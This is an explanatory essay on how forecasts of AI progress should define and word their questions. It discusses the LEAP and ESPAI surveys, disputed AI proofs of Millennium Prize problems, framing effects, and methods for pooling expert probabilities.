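A demonstration is usually the earliest event that anyone would call a solution. For continual learning, an outside group might have to confirm that an AI system, after six months in a job, does it as well as a person with the same experience and scores no worse than before on its original tests. This is close to what researchers mean by "solved", but a developer could meet the criterion by choosing a favourable job, spending heavily on it and not reporting failed attempts.

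Limits on cost and reliability help define what counts as a solution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, in one question about AI progress, counts a capability only if the system is about as reliable as a human professional and its computing costs no more than that professional's salary for the same working time. The cost limit makes the forecast partly about the price of computer chips, so whether to include one depends on the reader. An employer deciding whom to hire should want it, but someone worried about what a continually learning system might do should probably leave it out, because even an expensive first prototype would matter to them.

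Whether a model meets a benchmark threshold can depend on how it is tested, so a threshold is less objective than it looks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark built from interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave one model scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and the higher one came from a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

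A forecast that an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 was therefore right or wrong depending on a detail that the forecaster probably never mentioned. Both scores are legitimate. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is better for comparing models, while 99.9% is better evidence of what a company can achieve with its own tools. Anyone forecasting continual learning has to decide in advance what counts as a solution, because Mowshowitz would accept managing context as the solution, while a stricter reader would call it a workaround.

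LEAP's question on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, has an unusually careful benchmark rule. It specifies which organisation's reported scores count and which tiers of problems are included. If that organisation changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will commission a test on the version from April 2025. The institute will also step in if scores are no longer reported because models have passed 90%, and it may adjust or discard a score if a model was trained on the problems. Even so, the rule leaves the choice of harness to whoever runs the test. And if the organisation changes the problems because some were faulty, the forecast will be settled on the version that still contains the faulty ones.

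Adoption is further from the research problem than either of these. Checking the survey's term "widespread" requires a numerical threshold and someone to measure adoption, and often no one measures it. When LEAP asked what share of American ride-hailing trips would be driverless, no official figure existed. The institute had to estimate the current share at 0.27%, by dividing about 36,000 driverless rides a day by its own estimate of 13.6 million total daily rides. Counting AI systems that learn continually would be harder, because a company can tell whether a car has a driver but may not know what its software retains.

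Adoption can also lag far behind a solution. One respondent to the small survey thought AI companies had held back continual learning because they could not control what users would teach a system. Under an adoption criterion, that caution would look like a failure to solve the problem. Another respondent suspected that agents inside the companies already share a lot through saved files, which outsiders would not see. An adoption criterion can also overstate progress. If a memory feature in a popular chatbot counts, a forecaster can claim widespread continual learning without any research advance. Adoption is the worst of these criteria for judging whether a problem is solved, although it may be the best for a question about jobs.

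### Votes, and a vote share mistaken for a probability

Some problems have no good test, so the only practical criterion is whether experts consider them solved. Alignment is an obvious candidate, because a demonstration can show only that a system behaves well in the situations someone tried. LEAP has used expert votes in this way, but one vote led to a mistake, and the uncorrected figure is still in circulation.

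In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs up to five days long, and in the rapid one, no human freelance engineer can outperform it. The scenarios also cover novels, songs, household robots and much else. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one.

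The first release of the results described these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that respondents had been asked to predict a share of votes, not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, for example, does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

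The objection is correct, and a little algebra shows how much it matters. Let p be a respondent's probability that rapid progress happens. If it does, suppose they expect a share a of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise a share b, made up of people who read the evidence differently. The share they should expect overall is pa + (1 − p)b. If that comes to 23%, then p could be any of these:

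| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Probability of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

The vote share equals the probability in the first row, where the panel always agrees and is always right. In the other rows, the same answer of 23% corresponds to probabilities ranging from 7.5% to 46%. These figures assume that respondents gave an average over the possible outcomes. If they gave the single most likely outcome instead, their answers are even less informative about the probability. The post's writer illustrates this with the question of what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. A person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, and a person who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

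One of the LEAP report's authors replied on the forum and at first defended calling the figures probabilities, if the report added the words "best matching". The author also explained that asking experts to predict a vote lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. The institute later accepted the criticism. According to a 2 December 2025 update to the post, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Articles that still say experts see a "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030 are using the older wording.

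The exchange also showed a problem that rewording can't fix. The post's writer considered the slow scenario close to AGI, while the LEAP author mentioned people who thought AI had already reached it. When informed people disagree that much about the present, a vote in 2030 will partly measure what voters mean by the words. The result will also depend on who votes. LEAP plans to use a panel of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists, and a panel of neuroscientists or software engineers might well choose differently.

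In its second wave, LEAP also asked what share of its experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that "limited metacognition and continual learning" was a serious limitation of the best AI systems. This question combines two problems, and a system could improve at one without the other. Metacognition is a system's grasp of what it knows and how well it is doing. Calling a limitation "serious" is also a judgement about usefulness. If saved notes make continual learning unnecessary for most work, experts may stop calling its absence serious while the research problem remains open.

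### A test case from mathematics

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to tell whether a problem is solved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for each. By July 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. For 2040 the median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

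Under LEAP's rule, the answer is yes if the Clay Institute credibly reports that an AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped them substantially. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. If Clay reports nothing, the answer is no. This rule is much better than most criteria for judging whether an AI research problem is solved, because it has a fixed list of problems, an independent judge and a default answer.

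It had a serious test just over a year later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's system found a case in which the speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem under the direction of the company's mathematicians. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta says this gave mathematicians confidence that the result was right.

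The first doubt was about which problem the proof solves. Clay's official statement offers four routes to the prize. Two require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and the other two require an example of it breaking down but allow an outside force to push the fluid. OpenAI's example uses such a force, and the company says it satisfies both breakdown statements, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. Using a force fits the official wording, but it leaves open whether the flow can break down without one. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed on 20 November that it can, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Nobody can fully check their 79-page paper yet because it came without a file of numerical data needed for a key step.

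The second doubt was whether OpenAI's written paper and its Lean code give the same proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the paper explains a different proof from the one that was checked.

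How a forecast about this problem comes out therefore depends on the criterion. By early December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Criterion | Has AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem? |
|---|---|
| A published proof | Yes, since 8 September 2026 |
| A computer-checked proof | Yes, though the code and the paper differ |
| A statement by the Clay Institute | Arguable |
| A proof without an outside force | Claimed, but not yet checkable |
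| A Clay prize | No, and not before September 2028 at the earliest |

Only the third row matters for LEAP. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Institute welcomed the news that the problem "has apparently been settled" and described its process as deliberately unhurried. Readers could disagree about whether this is a credible report of a solution or, because of the word "apparently", only a report of an announcement. LEAP's rule does not specify how definite Clay has to be.

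The last row follows from the prize rules, which Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) describes. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, such as a leading peer-reviewed journal. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must be generally accepted by mathematicians. If Clay then thinks the work deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two specialists, and decides after they report. Even if OpenAI's paper had qualified on the day it came out, Clay could not award a prize before September 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. If the work never appears in a qualifying publication, the two-year period will never start, and a forecast tied to the prize will stay at "no" even if the proof is sound.

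Solving any one of the problems would be enough for LEAP's question, and a stronger candidate than Navier–Stokes has since appeared. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times reports that the next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and that the proof is correct. Checking the statement matters because a computer can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. The Clay Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that reaching the rigorous human understanding the institute requires would be arduous.

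LEAP's vote on AI assistance would also be hard to apply to this proof. Alpöge says the work produced more than 250,000 pages, which nobody has read in full. Five specialists would easily agree that a person could not have produced that without AI. But the rule also requires the mathematics to be original and important, which is hard to judge before someone understands it.

A third claim concerns a partial solution. The Yang–Mills problem in particle physics has two parts, and an OpenAI model produced a proof of the first. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by the company accepted the proof on 10 November, but said they did not claim to fully understand its 1,147-page written version. The second part remains unsolved, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, guesses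 that a solution is far off. Proving only the first part presumably doesn't count as a solution under LEAP's rule. But if a mathematician proves the second part in 2035, the AI will have substantially assisted in solving the whole problem.

The event LEAP asked about has very probably happened, within eighteen months of the question and about fourteen years before the 2040 deadline. The question itself could still stay open for years. When an institution decides whether a problem has been solved, a forecast covers both the discovery and the time the institution takes to confirm it, so readers should consider the two separately.

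The delay matters most for short forecasts. The invented forecaster in the first section gave continual learning a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027, 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. If the criterion requires three years of confirmation, the chance of a confirmed solution by the end of 2030 falls from 25% to 7%, because the discovery would have to come by the end of 2027. For 2040, the same delay lowers the chance only from 50% to about 45%. A low five-year probability may therefore reflect the time confirmation takes more than the difficulty of the problem.

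The mathematicians had an exact statement of each problem, published by Clay, and proofs that a computer can check line by line. Even so, reasonable criteria still gave different answers three months after OpenAI's announcement. Continual learning has no official problem statement and no comparable way to check a solution.

### A checklist for criteria

A criterion is usable if a stranger could apply it on the closing date and reach the same answer as the forecaster. To allow that, it should specify:

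- The level of performance that counts, if the problem is a matter of degree. "Learns a job as well as a human hire does in six months" is usable, and "learns effectively" is not.
- The permitted means. For continual learning, this includes whether saved notes count or only changed weights, and which harness the testers use.
- Any limit on cost or reliability.
- Whether a prototype or a partial solution is enough.
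- Who decides, on what evidence, and who takes over if they stop reporting.
- Whether the deadline applies to the discovery or to its confirmation.
- The answer to record if nobody can tell.

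## Wording the question

Two questions about the same event can get very different answers, even when a clear criterion defines the event. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format alone. ESPAI has the best evidence of framing effects in AI forecasting because its organisers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question.

### Naming the year or naming the probability

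In ESPAI, half the respondents get fixed-years questions. They give the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by each of three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For HLMI the dates are 10, 20 and 40 years away, because the organisers made a mistake in an early round and have kept it so that later rounds stay comparable. The other half get fixed-probabilities questions. They estimate how many years it will be until there is a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that AI has reached the milestone. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout the survey.

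The two formats produce different curves, even though both ask for three points on the same one. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 837 people with fixed-years questions put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the 875 people with fixed-probabilities questions put it 17 years away. Groups of that size, chosen at random, would almost never differ so much by luck. The well-known 2047 date is therefore a blend of the two groups' dates, 2057 and 2040.

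This casts more doubt on the date than on the change between rounds. Even the 34-year wait was shorter than the combined wait in 2022, and both rounds used both formats, so the move towards earlier dates is probably real.

The raw answers show where the two groups part. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the medians before any curve fitting. The fixed-probabilities group gave 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Straight lines between those points give a rough comparison with the fixed-years group:

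| Years ahead | Fixed-years group | Fixed-probabilities group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | about 77% |

The fixed-years group took twice as long to reach 10% (10 years instead of 5) and 50% (40 years instead of 20).

The answers fit poorly with one possible explanation, anchoring, which is the tendency to start from whatever number is in view and adjust it too little. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might take 20 as the sensible middle and put about 50% there, but the median for 20 years was only 30%. Full automation of labor (FAOL) provides a stricter test. The fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 70 years for an even chance of FAOL, which is later than any date the fixed-years group saw. Anchoring on those dates should have made the fixed-years group more optimistic about FAOL, but it was less optimistic, with a median of 10% for 50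 years ahead, when the other group's answers imply about 23%.

Anchoring may still affect forecasts of nearer milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the fixed-years group gave a median probability of 50% for 2043, the middle of its three dates, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected at least a 50% chance by 2043. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but it can't be the main cause of the gap between the two groups if it doesn't explain the gap for either HLMI or FAOL.

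The results don't fit another possible explanation, that people avoid extreme probabilities. People who avoid answers near 0% or 100% will go too high for near dates and too low for distant ones, so the fixed-years group should have given a higher probability than the other group at 10 years and a lower one at 40. It gave a lower one at all three dates. Many respondents also gave extreme answers. The median probability of FAOL within ten years was 0%, and more than a quarter of the fixed-years group were certain that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073.

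The explanation that fits best is that people think about different things when asked for a date than when asked for a probability. "How many years until there is an even chance?" presupposes that the chance will reach 50%, so people imagine the event and estimate how long it will take. When asked "How likely is it within 20 years?", they are more likely to think of reasons it might not happen. If so, the fixed-years group should give lower probabilities at every date, as it does in the table.

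It is also the hardest of these explanations to refute, because ESPAI did not record what respondents were thinking about when they answered. A better test would ask some people about dates 5, 10 and 20 years away and others about dates 20, 40 and 80 years away. If both groups gave the same answers for 20 years, that would rule out anchoring. The organisers could also ask some respondents to list obstacles before answering a fixed-probabilities question. If the explanation is right, these respondents should give later dates than the others.

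### Every task and every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger. HLMI requires unaided machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", which means machines could meet the same standard in every job. Both questions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The inconsistency over the job of AI researcher applies to all jobs: machines that can do every task can do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. It could even come first, since some human tasks are not part of any job. The definition of FAOL is also more lenient in one respect, because it requires only that the machines could be built. The answers go the other way:

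| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is much smaller for low probabilities. In 2023 the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037.

The organisers randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had much the same beliefs on average. The gap also appears in both formats. Adamczewski's medians for a 50% chance are 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, and his median probabilities for 20 years ahead are 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Depending on the event and the format, a reader could therefore be told that the median researcher gives machines a 2%, 30% or 50% chance of outperforming people at all work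 within 20 years.

Several differences between the questions could be responsible. The simplest is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People answering the FAOL question may allow for a war or an economic collapse, which would lower the probability they give. But this can't explain much. Suppose a disruption would rule out automation, and the chance of automation within 20 years is 30% without one. To lower that to 2%, the chance of a disruption within 20 years would have to be about 93%, and few AI researchers can think it is that high.

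The order of questions is a better candidate. Before the FAOL question, respondents give dates for the survey's four occupations, and then for the job they have named as one of the last to become automatable. When they reach FAOL, they have just thought about the hardest case they can imagine, and their FAOL date can't sensibly be earlier than their date for that job. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such prompt, and may picture ordinary office work when they read "every task".

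Among people given fixed-probabilities questions, the wait for the last job fell by about 32 years between 2022 and 2023, and the wait for FAOL fell by about 38, compared with about 12 for HLMI. This suggests that people base their FAOL date on the job they have just named, but the confidence intervals are very wide (5 to 59 years for the last job and 13 to 62 for FAOL).

If question order is the cause, the FAOL answers may be the more careful ones. A forecast about every task depends on the hardest task, and people who have just thought about the hardest job are better prepared to judge it. But a list of jobs may also lead people to think about customers, licences and trust, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. The later dates would then partly be forecasts of adoption.

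Question order can't fully explain the gap, because the gap appears before anyone reaches the FAOL question. In Grace and colleagues' plot of the 2023 results, the dates for surgeon and AI researcher come after the date for HLMI, even though each is only one job. Stronger evidence is that one of the 39 narrow tasks, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, also comes after HLMI. That question was about a task rather than an occupation and came without the list of jobs. Respondents apparently expect machines to do "every task" before one particular hard task, which makes sense only if many respondents don't take "every" literally.

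The most likely explanation is that the group asked about HLMI thought of most tasks, or typical ones, while the group asked about FAOL thought of the most difficult jobs, but this is a guess. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists. According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers who ran the 2024 round still find it unclear, though they think definitions and wording may play a part. The organisers could learn a lot by asking some people about FAOL without a list of jobs, and asking others to name the hardest task they can think of before answering about HLMI.

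A quoted ESPAI date for human-level AI will usually be the HLMI date, which Adamczewski found has had far more coverage than the FAOL date. A reader who cares about the last few things machines will learn to do should give the FAOL date at least as much weight.

### Answer options, fifty-fifty and examples

Some questions ask respondents to choose from preset ranges, and those ranges can end up in headlines. On ESPAI's question about whether users will know the true reasons for AI systems' choices in 2028, the median answer was "unlikely (10–40%)". A news story could fairly report this as a 10 to 40% chance within five years, but the range would look like one the experts had worked out themselves. The survey's designers set the range, and respondents selected it from the options they were given.

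The same word can also cover different ranges within one survey. In ESPAI's question on whether AI could speed up technological progress more than tenfold, "unlikely" means 21 to 40%. Someone who thinks an event has a 15% chance would therefore tick "unlikely" on the explanation question but "quite unlikely" on the other. Comparing how many people ticked "unlikely" on each would be meaningless. (For the explanation question, AI Impacts lists only 5% of respondents as answering "very unlikely", but its percentages then add up to 80%. The paper's figure of 26% must be the right one.)

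The way a question divides up the possibilities can change people's beliefs about how likely each one is. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people tend to start by giving every listed option equal probability and then adjust too little. People who knew more about the subject did this less, but even experts in decision analysis did it to some extent.

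Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that continual learning will be solved by the end of 2031, but gives answers halfway between that belief and an equal split across the options on the questionnaire. If the options are 2027–28, 2029, 2030, 2031 and "later or never", an equal split gives the first four a combined 80%, so the forecaster answers 55%. If the options are "by 2031", "2032 to 2050" and "later or never", an equal split gives the first 33%, so the same forecaster answers about 32%. A reader who sees a high five-year probability should check whether the questionnaire divided those five years into many options.

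This effect doesn't explain why ESPAI's two formats produced different HLMI forecasts. The dates 10, 20 and 40 years away divide the future into four periods, and splitting the probability equally among them would give 25%, 50% and 75% by those dates. The fixed-years group, which saw the dates, gave 10%, 30% and 50%. The other group's forecasts were about 23%, 50% and 77%, but that group never saw the dates, so the closeness to an equal split must be a coincidence.

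In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found that when people write 50%, they often mean that they have no idea. Averaging treats those answers as real estimates. Suppose 80 people give a 10% chance that continual learning will be solved by 2028, and 20 people with no opinion write 50%. The average is 18%, nearly double the estimate of those with an opinion. If those with an opinion gave answers above 50%, the same habit would pull the average down.

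ESPAI's respondents gave a median answer of "even chance" when asked whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. This is hard to interpret, because they may have weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or many of them may have had no idea. The change from "unlikely" in 2028 to "even chance" in 2043 also can't be read as fifteen years of expected progress, because the earlier question was about typical systems and the later one about at least some. Fixed-probabilities questions largely avoid the ambiguity of "even chance", since respondents give the year in which they expect the probability to reach 50%.

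The largest effect on record comes from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), an earlier Forecasting Research Institute report by Karger and colleagues. The institute asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. One group answered with a percentage, and their median was 5%. Another group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

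AI Impacts points out that the form of the answer changed along with the examples, so this result, which people often cite as an effect of the examples, may have two causes. A percentage box encourages whole numbers, the smallest of which above zero is 1%, while a "1 in X" box allows much smaller answers. To separate the two causes, a survey would need four groups, with and without examples in each form. AI Impacts also argues that rounding can't explain the 5%, because someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%. That seems right, but it assumes people had a number in mind before they saw the question. The simpler reading is that most of these graduates had no stable estimate and took their sense of scale from how the question was asked.

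The examples in a question are less likely to distort forecasts about research problems. If the true answer is around 30%, no choice of examples is likely to make AI researchers write one in a million. Grace and colleagues also suggest that their respondents' technical training may partly protect them. The danger is greater for forecasts over very short periods, such as the chance of solving alignment next year, where one expert may write 1% and another 0.001% even though neither could name anything they disagree about.

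### From a poor question to a good pair

If researchers are asked "When will AI solve continual learning?", the first word to replace is "solve". The replacement could be the demonstration described in the previous section, in which an outside group confirms that an AI system has learned an office job as well as a person would in six months, without losing its earlier abilities. A full version of the question would also settle the other points on that section's checklist.

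Asking when a problem will be solved assumes that it will be. "Will it be solved, and if so when?" is better, but still lets people answer with a single year. Respondents should give three points on their probability curve and be able to answer "never".

Dates can also confuse respondents. Some ESPAI respondents who were asked for a number of years wrote a calendar year instead, such as 2033 for ten years ahead, and the organisers had to convert their answers. Using calendar years throughout would prevent this. Others gave lower probabilities for later dates, and some of these respondents' probabilities added up to 100%, probably because they had read the dates as separate periods. A one-sentence reminder that each probability covers the whole time up to that date could help.

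If organisers ask the question in two versions, both should include the same assumptions, such as that science continues without disruption. For most readers it is better to leave that assumption out, because they want to know what will happen in the actual world. Organisers should also put the question before any list of related milestones, or randomise the order. It is best to leave out example probabilities and to include a "no opinion" box, so that people without a view don't write 50%.

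The finished pair, for a survey at the end of 2026, might look like this:

- **Fixed-years version.** "What is the probability that an outside group will have confirmed such a system by the end of 2031? By the end of 2036? By the end of 2046? Use any number from 0 to 100, including decimals. Each date includes all the earlier ones, so your answers should not fall, and they need not add up to 100. If you have no opinion, tick this box instead."
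- **Fixed-probabilities version.** "By the end of which year will there be a 10% chance that an outside group has confirmed such a system? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? Write a calendar year, or 'never' if the chance will not get that high. Your years should not get earlier as the chance rises. If you have no opinion, tick this box instead."

Each respondent should get one version of the question at random. It also helps to try both versions beforehand on a few people who think aloud as they answer, as AI Impacts does for ESPAI. This catches words that people misunderstand, but evidently it hasn't removed the difference in answers between formats.

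Asking one group of experts for probabilities by fixed years and another for the years matching fixed probabilities will probably produce two different curves. Suppose the fixed-years group gives medians of 15% by 2031, 30% by 2036 and 50% by 2046, while the fixed-probabilities group gives medians of 2028 for 10%, 2036 for 50% and 2055 for 90%. The second set implies about 25% by 2031. If the groups are large enough to rule out luck, an accurate summary for five years ahead is "15 to 25%, depending on how we asked". An average of 20% is a reasonable single figure, but only if the two original numbers appear beside it. Surveying more people would make each number more precise but would not bring them closer together.

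Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. A funder who would start a safety programme at any probability above 10% can go ahead, because both versions of the question produced estimates above that. A funder whose threshold is 20% needs another kind of evidence, because ESPAI's results give no reason to think either format is more accurate.

Many published forecasts use only one format, so a reader can ask what the other would have produced. If HLMI is any guide, a fixed-probabilities survey that puts an even chance ten years away might have put it twenty years away if it had used fixed years. This doubling comes from a single milestone, so it is useful for testing whether a plan would survive a later date, but not for correcting the forecast.

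With a small panel, the organiser can also ask each person both versions of the question, some days apart. If someone gives a 30% chance by 2036 in one and a 50% chance by 2036 in the other, the organiser can show them the contradiction and ask which answer they would keep. The organiser should save the original answers, because the size of the contradiction is a good measure of how firmly the person holds either view.

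## Combining many answers into one forecast

The 2023 ESPAI collected usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 1,714 people, but most readers saw only one year, 2047. The organisers got that year by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Some other reasonable ways of fitting and combining the curves give quite different dates.

### From three answers to a curve

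Each respondent's answers, in either question format, come down to three points, each made up of a number of years and a probability. After discarding unusable answers (fewer than 8% of the total in 2023), Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. The formula for its curve is:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ

Here t is the number of years after the survey. The number θ stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time, k sets its shape, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. When k is 1, the chance of success in the next year is always the same. When k is larger, that chance starts near zero and rises. For each person, a computer searches for the k and θ that make the following sum as small as possible, where p₁ is the probability that goes with t₁ years ahead, and so on:

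[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

The last step is to average the heights of everyone's curves at each date. AI Impacts calls the result the aggregate forecast, and the year quoted in headlines is when it reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two of the points and miss the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared gap is only 0.01, a small error by the procedure's measure, but the curve cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

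The same weakness affects people who think the event may never happen. Suppose someone gives 10 years for a 10% chance, 30 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%, which implies more than a 10% chance that the problem will never be solved. In 2023 the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years. The best-fitting gamma curve passes through the first two points, is unaffected by the third, and reaches 90% after about 70 years. Grace and colleagues report that changing the number they used for "never" made no difference to the results. That is expected if the third point doesn't affect the fit, so it doesn't show that the fit represents these people fairly.

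Fortunately, few people wrote "never". In Adamczewski's tables, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Even if answers of "never" accounted for all of that, at most about one respondent in 200 gave one. How "never" is treated could matter much more in a survey about alignment, if many researchers doubt that a solution exists.

A larger problem is that much of the curve covers dates that respondents were never asked about. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answers in the fixed-years group were 0% for 10 years ahead, 2% for 20 and 10% for 50. A person who gave those answers has not said when the other 90% of the probability falls. A gamma curve through the last two points reaches 50% after about 160 years, while a log-normal curve, another standard choice for waiting times, reaches it after about 230. Both give less than 1% for 10 years ahead, so the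 answers provide almost no basis for choosing between them.

### Three experts and four averages

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each think that the chance of solving continual learning is the same every year, given that nobody has solved it yet. Ana's probability that it will have been solved reaches 50% after 5 years, Ben's after 15 and Carla's after 50. If a person's probability takes m years to reach 50%, their probability of a solution within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The probability of a solution within five years is therefore 50% for Ana, 20.6% for Ben and 6.7% for Carla.

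There are three common rules for pooling those probabilities. The mean adds them and divides by three, which gives 25.8%. The median takes the middle one, 20.6%. The third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three people's odds are 1, 0.260 and 0.072. The cube root of their product is 0.265, which converts back to a probability of 21.0%.

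| Years ahead | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 20.6% | 6.7% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| 15 | 87.5% | 50% | 18.8% | 52.1% | 50% | 54.0% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 90.1% | 50% | 80.0% | 90.1% | 95.5% |

The results differ by about five percentage points at five years and four at 15 years, but by more than 15 at 50 years. The combined forecast reaches 50% at fairly similar times, after 13.8 years with the mean, 15 with the median and 13.6 with pooled odds.

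A fourth method is to average the three people's waits of 5, 15 and 50 years, which gives 23.3 years, almost ten years later than the mean curve's 13.8. When years are averaged, one late answer can raise the result without limit. If Carla's wait were 500 years instead of 50, the average wait would rise to 173 years, but the mean curve would still reach 50% after about 18, because no one can contribute less than 0% to an average of probabilities. In the ESPAI data, the mean answer for a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years and the median was 40. Averaging years is therefore rarely justified in a survey that lets people give very large numbers.

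The mean of the probabilities suits a reader who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. It equals the probability you would get by picking an expert at random and believing them. The averages for separate periods also still add up to 100%. The mean's main weakness is that it takes little account of how extreme an answer is. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who answer 1% and 10%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the first person had instead answered 0.1%, which is ten times lower, the mean would fall only to 5.05%.

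Pooled odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0% in that example. This is better if the person who wrote 0.1% had good reason to choose it over 1%, as a practised forecaster might, but much worse if they just meant "very unlikely". A single answer of 0% also makes the pooled odds zero, however many people disagree, because the rule multiplies the odds together. ESPAI has many answers of 0% and 100%, so Adamczewski had to replace extreme answers with milder ones before using the rule, and the result depends heavily on the replacements. When he limited answers to between about 10% and 90%, pooled odds gave roughly the same curve as the mean. He considers those limits far too strict, since half the respondents had to name years for exactly those two probabilities.

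The median is best when some of the answers are probably mistakes, because a misread question or a joke barely affects it. It also gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the years or of the probabilities. But it may not reflect the views of nearly half the group. If 51 experts say 5% and 49 say 90%, the median is 5%, and it jumps to 90% if two of the 51 switch to 90%. The mean or the median is safer for a mass survey of people with little forecasting experience, while pooled odds make more sense for a small group of experienced forecasters.

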